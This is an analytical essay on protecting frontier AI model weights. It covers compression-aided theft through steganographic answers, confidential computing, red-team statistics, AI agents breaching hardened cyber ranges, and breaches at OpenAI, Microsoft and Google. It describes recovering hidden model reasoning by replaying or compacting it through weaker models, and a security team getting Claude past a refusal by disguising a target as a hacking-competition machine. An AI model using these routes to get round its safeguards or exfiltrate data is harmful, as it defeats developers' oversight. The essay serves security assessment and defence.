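Companies commonly compress models by a factor of two, and sometimes four, to make them cheaper to run. They can compress only so far because the model still has to work at full speed. A thief can compress the weights much further, then take as long as needed to repair the damage by retraining the model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues set out to measure how much this helps.

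The study assumes the kind of patient attacker typical of states, who has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker cannot physically remove a drive, so the weights have to leave over the network. The defender limits the server's bandwidth to what customers need and inspects all outgoing traffic. The attacker therefore hides pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and collects them through fake customer accounts. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes attackers of this class from its scope, so the study tests the bandwidth limit against a stronger attacker than the standard covers.

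Brown and colleagues tested their method on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that still need to run quickly. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Score with the thief's method | Score with AQLM |
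|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The third row shows the main result. At 1.15 bits per parameter the small model lost only 1.6 points, while AQLM reduced it to guessing. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. They also write that it did not reduce performance, which slightly overstates the result, because the model gave the correct next token in ordinary web text about a third less probability on average. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of retraining, roughly 0.01 per cent of what the original training had used. Random weights given the same retraining scored no better than chance, so the model's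 knowledge had survived in the compressed file.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits per parameter and scoring below the uncompressed small model. A thief would have been better off taking the small model at 2 bits per parameter, which scored seven points higher and took up less than a third of the space. Brown and colleagues had retrained the larger model on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the small model. More retraining might well have closed much of the gap, though they did not show that it would.

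Brown and colleagues nevertheless suspect that large models are easier to compress. In the Pythia family of models, the compressed weights stayed closer to the originals as the models grew. For Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, the error stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold compression. But this error measures only how far the compressed weights differ from the originals. They did not run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models, so the result does not show that a model compressed this much would still work. None of the tests covered a frontier model or the long tasks for which people now use such models, where a small loss at each step could add up.

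### How much compression helps the thief

To connect compression with theft, Brown and colleagues use a simple model. The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the weights in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the data each user receives per day, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

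The estimates are based on a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes. They assume up to 200,000 fake accounts, a hidden share of up to a tenth, compression to 1/32 of the original size and a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection. Putting the upper values into the formula gives these results.

| What each user receives per day | Time without compression | Time at 1/32 | Chance of success without and with compression |
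|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% and 83% |
| Also one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% and 99.6% |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | Over 99% for both |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | Over 99% for both |

Brown and colleagues summarise their finding as a reduction from months to days, which fits the second row. For a service that sends only text, compression shortens the theft from 16 years to about six months. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft about 51-fold, more than compression does. This suggests that developers could slow theft without changing the weights by generating images and voice on separate machines, so that the server holding the language model sends out only text. Brown and colleagues recommend this separation and the strict upload limits that Greenblatt proposed in 2024.

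The text-only result depends heavily on the guess about detection. If the daily chance of detection is 1 per cent instead of 0.1, the thief's chance of success with compression falls from 83 to 15 per cent. The model also keeps the detection rate fixed however hard the attacker works, although smuggling data through 200,000 accounts would surely be riskier than using 200. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this. They also leave out the computing the thief would have to do on the victim's server to compress the weights. Compression to 1/32 leaves half a bit per parameter, slightly less than in their harshest test, where the small model lost 8 points. The study makes a good case that a defender should not base a cap on the uncompressed size of the weights, but it is much weaker as a forecast of how long a real theft would take.

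### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights. The first makes the weights harder to compress. They retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a later model of the same small size, with a penalty for regular patterns that a compressor could exploit. This made compression only 3 to 10 per cent less effective. In the one-terabyte example, it would add at most about 14 hours to the 6 days the thief already needs.

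In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed another defence, which changes the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does, so pieces stolen in different weeks should no longer fit together. Shlegeris also described how an attacker might undo the changes. Brown and colleagues tested such a counterattack on a single layer and recovered useful weights within tens of training steps. Recovering the whole model at once proved much harder. The defence may therefore make theft more difficult, but a developer could not count on it.

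Brown and colleagues prefer the third defence, a forensic watermark. They hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model, recording where and when that copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and they could still read the whole label after further training on 1.2 million tokens. This was a mild test, because the thief in their scenario drastically compresses the weights and then retrains on around a thousand times as much text. They also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark does not prevent theft, but it can help a developer trace the breach if someone later gets hold of the stolen weights, which may never happen if a state runs them in secret.

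A defender can also try to reduce the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues cite work on inference verification, which checks that an answer came from the model and so makes steganography harder. By October 2026 Anthropic's live service was running a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. Its roadmap describes no trial in which someone tried to smuggle data past the check.

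### Confidential computing

The thief in the compression study starts with the unencrypted weights, which confidential computing is meant to prevent. A company can easily encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for large models. Confidential computing therefore creates a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The hardware also disables debugging tools and issues an attestation, a signed proof of which code is running. A separate server releases the key to the weights only after checking this proof.

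Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out what a model owner would need for this. The protection has to extend from the main processor to the AI accelerators, which are separate devices. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can create their own protected environment. Designers have to attach other accelerators to a protected environment on the main processor. The cloud provider has to guarantee that nobody has obtained the hardware's signing key, since anyone who had it could forge attestations. Outsiders can't easily verify a provider's restrictions on its own staff, although a third party has reviewed those of Amazon's Nitro System.

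For SL4 and SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite three further conditions from RAND. The environment must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be created inside it and never leave, and the code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. The two companies cover running finished models, but not training them or the fast links between accelerators.

Anthropic's own design falls short of the full list. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted program that decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerator and accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed. As long as this program runs correctly, the rest of the server can change often without affecting security. But the features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. Until they were, Anthropic would rely on its cloud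 providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates customers on a shared machine. The paper describes the work as early research and reports no attack on the design.

However, researchers have attacked the underlying hardware. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The device costs less than $1,000 to build. The team recovered secret keys from protected environments on current Intel and AMD processors. On Intel machines these included keys that sign attestations, and the team showed that forged attestations could also undermine Nvidia's protection for accelerators. That autumn, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham also presented Battering RAM, which broke Intel and AMD protections on machines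 with older memory using a device that costs about $50.

Both attacks require physical access to the server, so a remote hacker could not use them directly. A data-centre technician might, as might an intelligence service that recruited one or tampered with the server before delivery. The equipment is cheap enough that its use is not limited to the richest states. Confidential computing still blocks an attacker who has taken over a server remotely, which is a large part of the threat. It offers much less protection against whoever controls the building, and under Anthropic's design its providers do.

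*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research, ranks confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for AI security work and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Three of its authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI developers. The hardware module's high ranking suggests that the specialists do not consider existing chips sufficient.

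### From one defence to a whole company

A good result for one defence may change a company's overall risk very little, because attackers can switch routes. Suppose a thief has a 40 per cent chance of stealing the weights over the network and a 20 per cent chance of getting them by bribing an administrator. A cap that reduces the first figure to 1 per cent is an excellent result in an experiment, but the thief then turns to bribery, and the company's risk falls only from 40 to 20 per cent. Anthropic similarly writes in its roadmap that security is about "the strength of the weakest link".

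Real systems are also messier than experimental ones. Brown and colleagues assume that every byte leaves through a single inspected channel, but a developer has several data centres, cloud providers, backups and research tools. When Anthropic introduced its cap, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. Most companies have such exceptions, and one forgotten connection can make a cap irrelevant. The added complexity can also favour the defender. A live service may have alarms, decoys and alert staff, and a thief would have to avoid all of them for weeks. The compression study reduces these defences to a single guessed number. Someone has to attack a particular company as a whole to find out which effect is larger there.

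## Red teams, penetration tests and flaws found by outsiders

Companies can learn how well their defences work together when someone attacks them. Some hire professional attackers, many pay rewards to anyone who reports a flaw, and occasionally researchers break in uninvited. The rules and the attacker's starting point differ each time, and readers need to know both to interpret a success or a failure.

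### Who may attack what

The table shows typical terms for four kinds of test, though contracts vary.

| | What the tester may attack | How long | Starting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | An agreed list of systems | Days to a few weeks | Often accounts, documents or source code |
| Red-team exercise | Most of the organisation, including staff and buildings, in pursuit of a set goal | Weeks to months | None, or a foothold that the company provides |
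| Bug bounty | Systems that the company has listed publicly | Open-ended | The same as any customer |
| Unsolicited research | Whatever the researcher chooses, at the researcher's own legal risk | Up to the researcher | The same as any customer |

Penetration testers look for as many flaws as they can find in an agreed list of systems, while a red team needs only one route to its goal, such as copying the model weights. Most employees don't know that a red-team exercise is under way, so it also tests whether anyone notices the attack and how quickly they respond. This makes it more informative about weight theft than a penetration test, because a cap on outgoing data helps only if someone catches the thief in time.

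The access a red team starts with can change what its result means. Suppose a team begins with an ordinary employee's laptop and account, and reaches the model weights in a week. The company has learnt that an employee, or anyone who took over an employee's laptop, could do the same, but it still doesn't know how hard it would be for an outsider to take over the laptop.

RAND's lists require trial attempts to steal the weights, but only at SL4 and above. A company could truthfully announce that it had passed a penetration test even if the testers had spent two weeks on its customer website and never tried to reach a model.

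### "Red teaming" that does not test the building or the network

AI developers also use the term "red teaming" for attempts to make a model produce something it should withhold, such as instructions for a weapon. This tests the model's behaviour and the filters around it, but not the security of the servers that store its weights.

OpenAI hides the raw reasoning its models produce while working out an answer, because a competitor could use it to train an imitation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal evaluation in which automated attackers tried to recover the hidden reasoning from an earlier request. On average, 54.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. These results are not evidence about security against intruders.

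This is a large improvement on a real problem, but both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. A small success rate also matters more when attackers can try many times. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, one campaign in July 2026 made 16,000 extraction requests. If each had a 0.2 per cent chance of success, about 32 would succeed, compared with about 8,600 at the earlier rate. All these attackers use the model as customers do, so the evaluation does not test whether an intruder could reach the servers.

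### What developers disclose about tests of their own systems

In March 2025 OpenAI announced that SpecterOps, an American security company, was running simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The announcement showed that the tests took place, but not whether the attackers had reached anything important. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it expected its ASL-3 protections to undergo independent testing by expert red-teamers. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's announcement, because it does not show that any test took place.

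The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own non-profit body, gives no results either. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2026 its director testified to a committee of the US Congress that penetration testing and red-teaming are among the controls "foundational to all cybersecurity", but he did not say how often the six companies run such tests or what the testers find (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

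Developers could keep a red team's route secret and still publish a few facts of little use to an attacker, such as the goal of the exercise, what access the testers started with, how many attempts they made, how long they had and how long it took anyone to notice them. Without these facts, an outsider can't tell a company that repelled a three-month attempt to steal its weights from one that only had its website scanned.

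### A route through OpenAI's help forum

Outside researchers publish much more, partly because publicity is their reward. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how a small security company reached the accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July 2026. The company gained access to OpenAI's internal code less than 72 hours after first finding a flaw.

The researchers began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. When a user uploads a certain type of image, the forum passes it to libheif, a widely used open-source library. The library's maintainers had changed the vulnerable code a year earlier but had not labelled the change as a security fix, so the version in Discourse's software still had the flaw. A specially made image could run an attacker's code on the forum's server.

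Control of the help forum was unusually valuable because people could sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts, and a fault in OpenAI's sign-in system let whoever controlled the forum take over the accounts of its active members. One OpenAI employee had connected Codex, the company's coding agent, to its internal code repository. The researchers told the employee's Codex to submit a proposed change to the repository, and stopped there.

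The proposal proved that they had access, and they say they read no internal code. An attacker with the same access could have read the code to gain algorithmic insights. The proposal does not show that they could have reached the weights. It also does not show that they could have altered OpenAI's software, since companies normally review proposed changes before accepting them.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and paid $6,500. It said that its bug bounty had explicitly excluded testing against the forum, and that the award covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* is therefore only partly right to describe the researchers as taking part in the bounty programme. A tester who kept to the programme's scope could not have used this route, though a criminal might well have found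 it.

Hacktron attacked OpenAI as part of a longer campaign against companies that used the same library. The whole campaign took three researchers two months and less than $3,000 in AI usage. These resources are closer to a lone professional's (OC2) than a criminal gang's (OC3), yet the assessments reported in December placed OpenAI at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop such gangs. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI had fixed the flaw by then and a company can protect its weights much better than its code. But the episode is a reason not to apply the rating to everything the company owns.

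The researchers also knew of only one company in the whole campaign, Shopify, that had detected their activity, although they had sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them. Other companies may have noticed without telling the researchers.

### Hidden reasoning and an open database

Discoveries about hidden reasoning show how fixing one flaw can leave a related one open. Developers send customers the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes a cryptographer's weekend project on this system. The cryptographer did not consider the vulnerability particularly exciting, but other researchers then turned the idea into a working attack. Tom's Hardware reports that they passed a frontier model's encrypted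 reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. This worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer repeat the same attacks.

In August 2026, Xint, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, discovered a gap in OpenAI's defences against this attack. It published its work on 26 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* explains that OpenAI's service can compress a long conversation into an encrypted summary, a process called compaction. The defences stopped customers from passing one model's reasoning directly to another, but did not cover compaction, because the same model produced and compressed the reasoning. Xint had GPT-5.6 Sol generate and compress some reasoning, then asked the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to repeat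 their input word for word. This recovered the reasoning at every setting Xint tried.

OpenAI confirmed the flaw, deployed a fix on 23 October and paid $6,000. Xint argued that the technique could have let someone build an imitation of OpenAI's frontier models at scale, but did not report training one. The attack would have helped a competitor learn from a model's outputs, but it gave no access to the weights or the machines holding them.

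Outsiders sometimes need no attack technique to find a flaw. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Because this was a failure of basic security, it is better evidence of how careful the company generally was at the time than a sophisticated break-in would have been.

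All these discoveries began with services that anyone could reach over the internet, because those are the systems outsiders can examine. Few outside researchers could test a server that stores model weights, so the lack of public reports of flaws in one is weak evidence that it is secure. People who do find a way to the weights have little financial reason to report it if the usual reward is about $6,000 and a foreign intelligence service would probably pay far more.

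### What ten failed attacks can rule out

A successful attack, even if it was the testers' only attempt, proves that a route existed for someone with their starting access. A failed attack proves much less, because the testers may have lacked time or skill, or missed the right route.

Suppose ten red teams attack a company and all ten fail. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is

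(1 − p)^10

Ten straight failures would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening if the true success rate, p, were above 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the tests therefore rule out success rates above about 26 per cent, but no lower rate. At a rate of 26 per cent, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of ten real attackers got in.

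More tests lower the upper limit on the attackers' success rate, but slowly. A company would need 59 failed attacks in a row to bring the limit down to 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it down to 1 per cent. Full red-team exercises take weeks or months, so a company may have only a few results. After three failed attacks, the limit is still 63 per cent. An analyst may have other reasons to think the true rate is much lower, such as a well-designed network, but the tests alone do not establish it.

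The calculation also favours the company because it assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts by the same people with the same tools may all fail for the same reason. If a team would either always get in or never get in, its ten attempts count as only one observation, and the limit rises from 26 per cent to 95 per cent.

It also applies only to attackers like those tested. Ten failures by commercial testers who each had a month and were not allowed to bribe anyone are little evidence of how an intelligence service would do with a year and the freedom to bribe staff. For the same reason, a company can't conclude from ten failures by outsiders that the risk from insiders is also below 26 per cent.

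### AI agents attack a hardened network

AI agents can now carry out some attacks on their own, which changes who could mount the kinds of attack these tests cover. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built as targets. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI described that network as "weakly defended", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Success there is therefore little evidence that a model could breach a company with good security.

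AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two such models had solved it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for corporate work, administration and research. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each computer for attacks. The builders did not deliberately include a way through these defences. The AI agent began on a machine with network access but no account, and had to obtain the research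 network's main administrator's scrambled password, which would give it control of that network's Windows systems.

| Model | Result | Median time per successful run | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. By the same reasoning as for failures, 12 successes out of 12 rule out a true success rate below about 78 per cent under these test conditions. The agents formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

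The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. A mistake in a router's settings let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was switched off because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The goal was also narrower than stealing a frontier model, since a thief would still have to find the weights and copy terabytes of data out past any cap on outgoing traffic.

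The most important gap is that no people or AI systems investigated alarms from the automatic monitoring software or shut the intruder out. An alert security team would have many chances to notice an attacker who runs experiments on a company's internal services for 15 hours. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, said that the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

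A separate evaluation also suggests that models have improved much more at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, compared with 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85. On evasion tasks the two models scored 52 and 51 per cent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the two evaluators probably mean different degrees of protection by the word.

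The word matters because OpenAI uses it to define its Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. The behaviour AISI saw on Zero Energy resembles the second condition, though the target was simulated.

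Other considerations make the results look worse for defenders. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, and better software around the agent, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. A median run cost $168, so the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur would pay for five. The amateur would first have to obtain a model whose safeguards did not get in the way, which is a real obstacle, but attackers can sometimes get around safeguards. Claude Opus 5 refused to write an attack for a remote machine until Hacktron made the machine look like part of a hacking competition. TechRadar, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the team had a special version of Claude for qualified security practitioners, so ordinary users might have met more resistance.

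### Senator Warner's account of Mythos

At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release.

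The claim is second-hand, and International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no government agency had publicly confirmed it. The Economist's quotation of Warner spread on social media as news that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* corrected this, citing an International Business Times report that the government's own red teams had used Mythos in an internal test. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. He thought the result surely depended on combining Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and he regretted quoting the remark without caveats.

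Nobody has said publicly which systems the testers attacked, how many there were, what "broke into" meant, or what access the test started with. Without these details, the result is hard to interpret. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers probably placed the model inside them or gave it some connection. If so, the test would show how fast Mythos can spread through a network, but very little about whether a foreign attacker could get into one.

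Even a weak version of the claim would matter for RAND's scale, though, because SL5 follows the US government's requirements for guarding secrets. If a model can move quickly through networks that meet those requirements, a developer that adopted the requirements would be less secure than the scale implies. Warner's remark is too vague to establish this, but a government that has run such tests could check it.

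### What happens to last year's tests

The Zero Energy results show how quickly a passed test can lose its value. A company with the same network could have tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol, seen every attack fail, and reported the result in good faith. GPT-6 Astra would then have broken in every time, although the network had not changed. Similarly, in Hacktron's work, Claude Opus 4.8 struggled over several sessions to produce a working attack on the forum software with its normal protections switched on, but Claude Opus 5 produced one within hours of its release.

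The NCSC has advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. This seems right for network tests that found no way in, because the attackers of late 2026 differ from those the company tested against. The 26 per cent limit after ten failed attacks applies only to the earlier attackers. A successful attack is still informative, because if a red team reached the weights in 2025 and the company has not closed the route, a stronger attacker can still use it.

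Whether companies can plan for this depends on how predictable progress is. In his June testimony, Meserole argued that the latest models' cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone. If he is right, a company could estimate when its last test will go out of date. But AISI, which measures these abilities, expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026 and was wrong. Repeating the tests whenever a much stronger model appears would be safer.

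AI agents also make repetition much cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 59 runs would come to about $10,000, and if the runs were independent, 59 failures would lower the limit on that model's success rate to 5 per cent. No company could afford 59 human red-team exercises. Frontier developers are especially well placed to run these tests with AI agents, because they have their newest models before anyone else and can switch off the safeguards. However, runs of one model may all miss the same flaws, so their failure would not show that a skilled person working with that model, or a different model, would also fail.

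Agents on a network also do not test whether an employee would accept a bribe or whether a visitor could plant a device in an office. Developers still need people to test those routes of attack, over weeks or months and at much greater expense.

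## The public record of breaches

Unlike red teams and researchers, thieves don't tell a company when they have broken in, so a real breach becomes public only if somebody notices it and discloses it. The public record is short and contains no confirmed case of an attacker breaking into a frontier developer and stealing its model weights. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, found no public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and no developer or government appears to have confirmed one since.

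RAND's count of one or two leaked models need not contradict this, because a model can leak without a break-in. In March 2023, for example, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta gave copies to approved researchers.

The table lists three cases in which intruders or insiders took something else from a company involved in frontier AI.

| Case | What the attacker reached | Attacker | Time unnoticed | How it became public |
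|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Employees' online discussions of the company's technology | A hacker whom OpenAI believed to be a private individual | Not publicly known | A newspaper report in July 2024 |
| Google, from May 2022 | More than 500 files, mainly on chips and data-centre software | Linwei Ding, an employee | 19 months from the first upload | A US indictment in March 2024 |
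| Microsoft, from November 2023 | Emails of senior executives and of security and legal staff | A group that Microsoft attributes to Russian intelligence | Six to seven weeks | Microsoft's own announcement, a week after it noticed |

### OpenAI's internal forum

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, relies on two people familiar with the incident. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The hacker therefore took algorithmic insights, though the report does not establish how valuable they were.

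OpenAI's executives told their staff about the intrusion in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They gave two reasons: the stolen material included nothing about customers or partners, and they took the intruder for a private individual who, as far as they knew, was not working for another country. The public learned of the intrusion about 15 months later.

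Both reasons could also apply to a theft of weights, because weights are not customer records and a state operation may at first look like the work of one person, especially if the victim investigates without law enforcement. OpenAI would probably treat stolen weights as more serious than stolen forum posts. Still, it knew about a theft of technical secrets for more than a year before the public heard of it.

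If the executives were right about the hacker, the breach also reflects poorly on OpenAI's defences at the time, because a private individual working alone belongs in RAND's two lowest attacker classes, OC1 and OC2. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. It said his security concerns were not the reason and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

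Developers also saw less at stake in those years. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that the theft of its latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. A company that believes this has little reason to alert the authorities. Not alerting them would be harder to justify if the stolen model could break into a defended network by itself.

### Microsoft's email

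Microsoft is relevant because it has long run OpenAI's models on its cloud. In January 2024 it announced that a group it attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service had been reading the emails of some senior executives and other staff since late November. The group got in by guessing the password of an old test account. In March Microsoft added that the hackers had used information from the emails to reach some of its source code.

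Chinese hackers had also used Microsoft's systems to launch a wide-ranging attack on US government networks. The company's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about the attack in June 2024, according to The Star.

Neither operation is known to have exposed an AI model. They are evidence of what states can do to a company with decades of security experience, and a developer that relies on such a company has some of its secrets in the supplier's systems and correspondence. But corporate email has to be accessible to thousands of people and devices. A developer can guard a few servers that hold model weights much more tightly, so these breaches don't show that the same group could have taken a model just as easily.

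### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case involves an insider, Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps its data centres use AI chips efficiently. The original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), alleges that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. In June 2022 a young Chinese technology company offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large models.

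Google had defences that should have made this difficult. It monitored and logged file transfers, restricted sensitive documents to staff whose work required them, and compared where employees connected to its network with where they scanned their badges. Ding got round the monitoring by copying text into a notes application, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though he was at work.

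On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a different personal account. Google noticed within six days. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 500 earlier files, and Google did not find them until 29 December, after it learnt that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its staff then suspended his access and found the uploads in his network activity history, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) also reports.

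Google therefore had a record of the transfers all along, but nobody searched for it until 587 days after the first upload. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He therefore did this in the three weeks between signing a statement promising Google that he had kept nothing and Google's discovery of the uploads.

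Ding's own publicity exposed him. The Wire China describes a slide from his Beijing presentation in which he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing systems with tens of thousands of chips. A thief who quietly joined a foreign laboratory might have given Google no reason to look at the old logs. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

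The jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets about Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The Justice Department's account of the verdict does not mention model weights. A rival could use these secrets to train models more cheaply, but would still have to train them. Google did not stop one insider from taking valuable technical documents in 2022 and 2023, but the case does not show whether he, or anyone with similar access, could have taken a model.

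The Ding case also shows how hard it is to prove that a theft served a state. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, and an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The defence had argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

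Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the trade-secret convictions stood and that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors with search warrants and an 11-day trial could not prove the link to a government, so outsiders who know of a breach only from the news should be cautious about saying which of RAND's attacker classes was behind it.

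### Distillation

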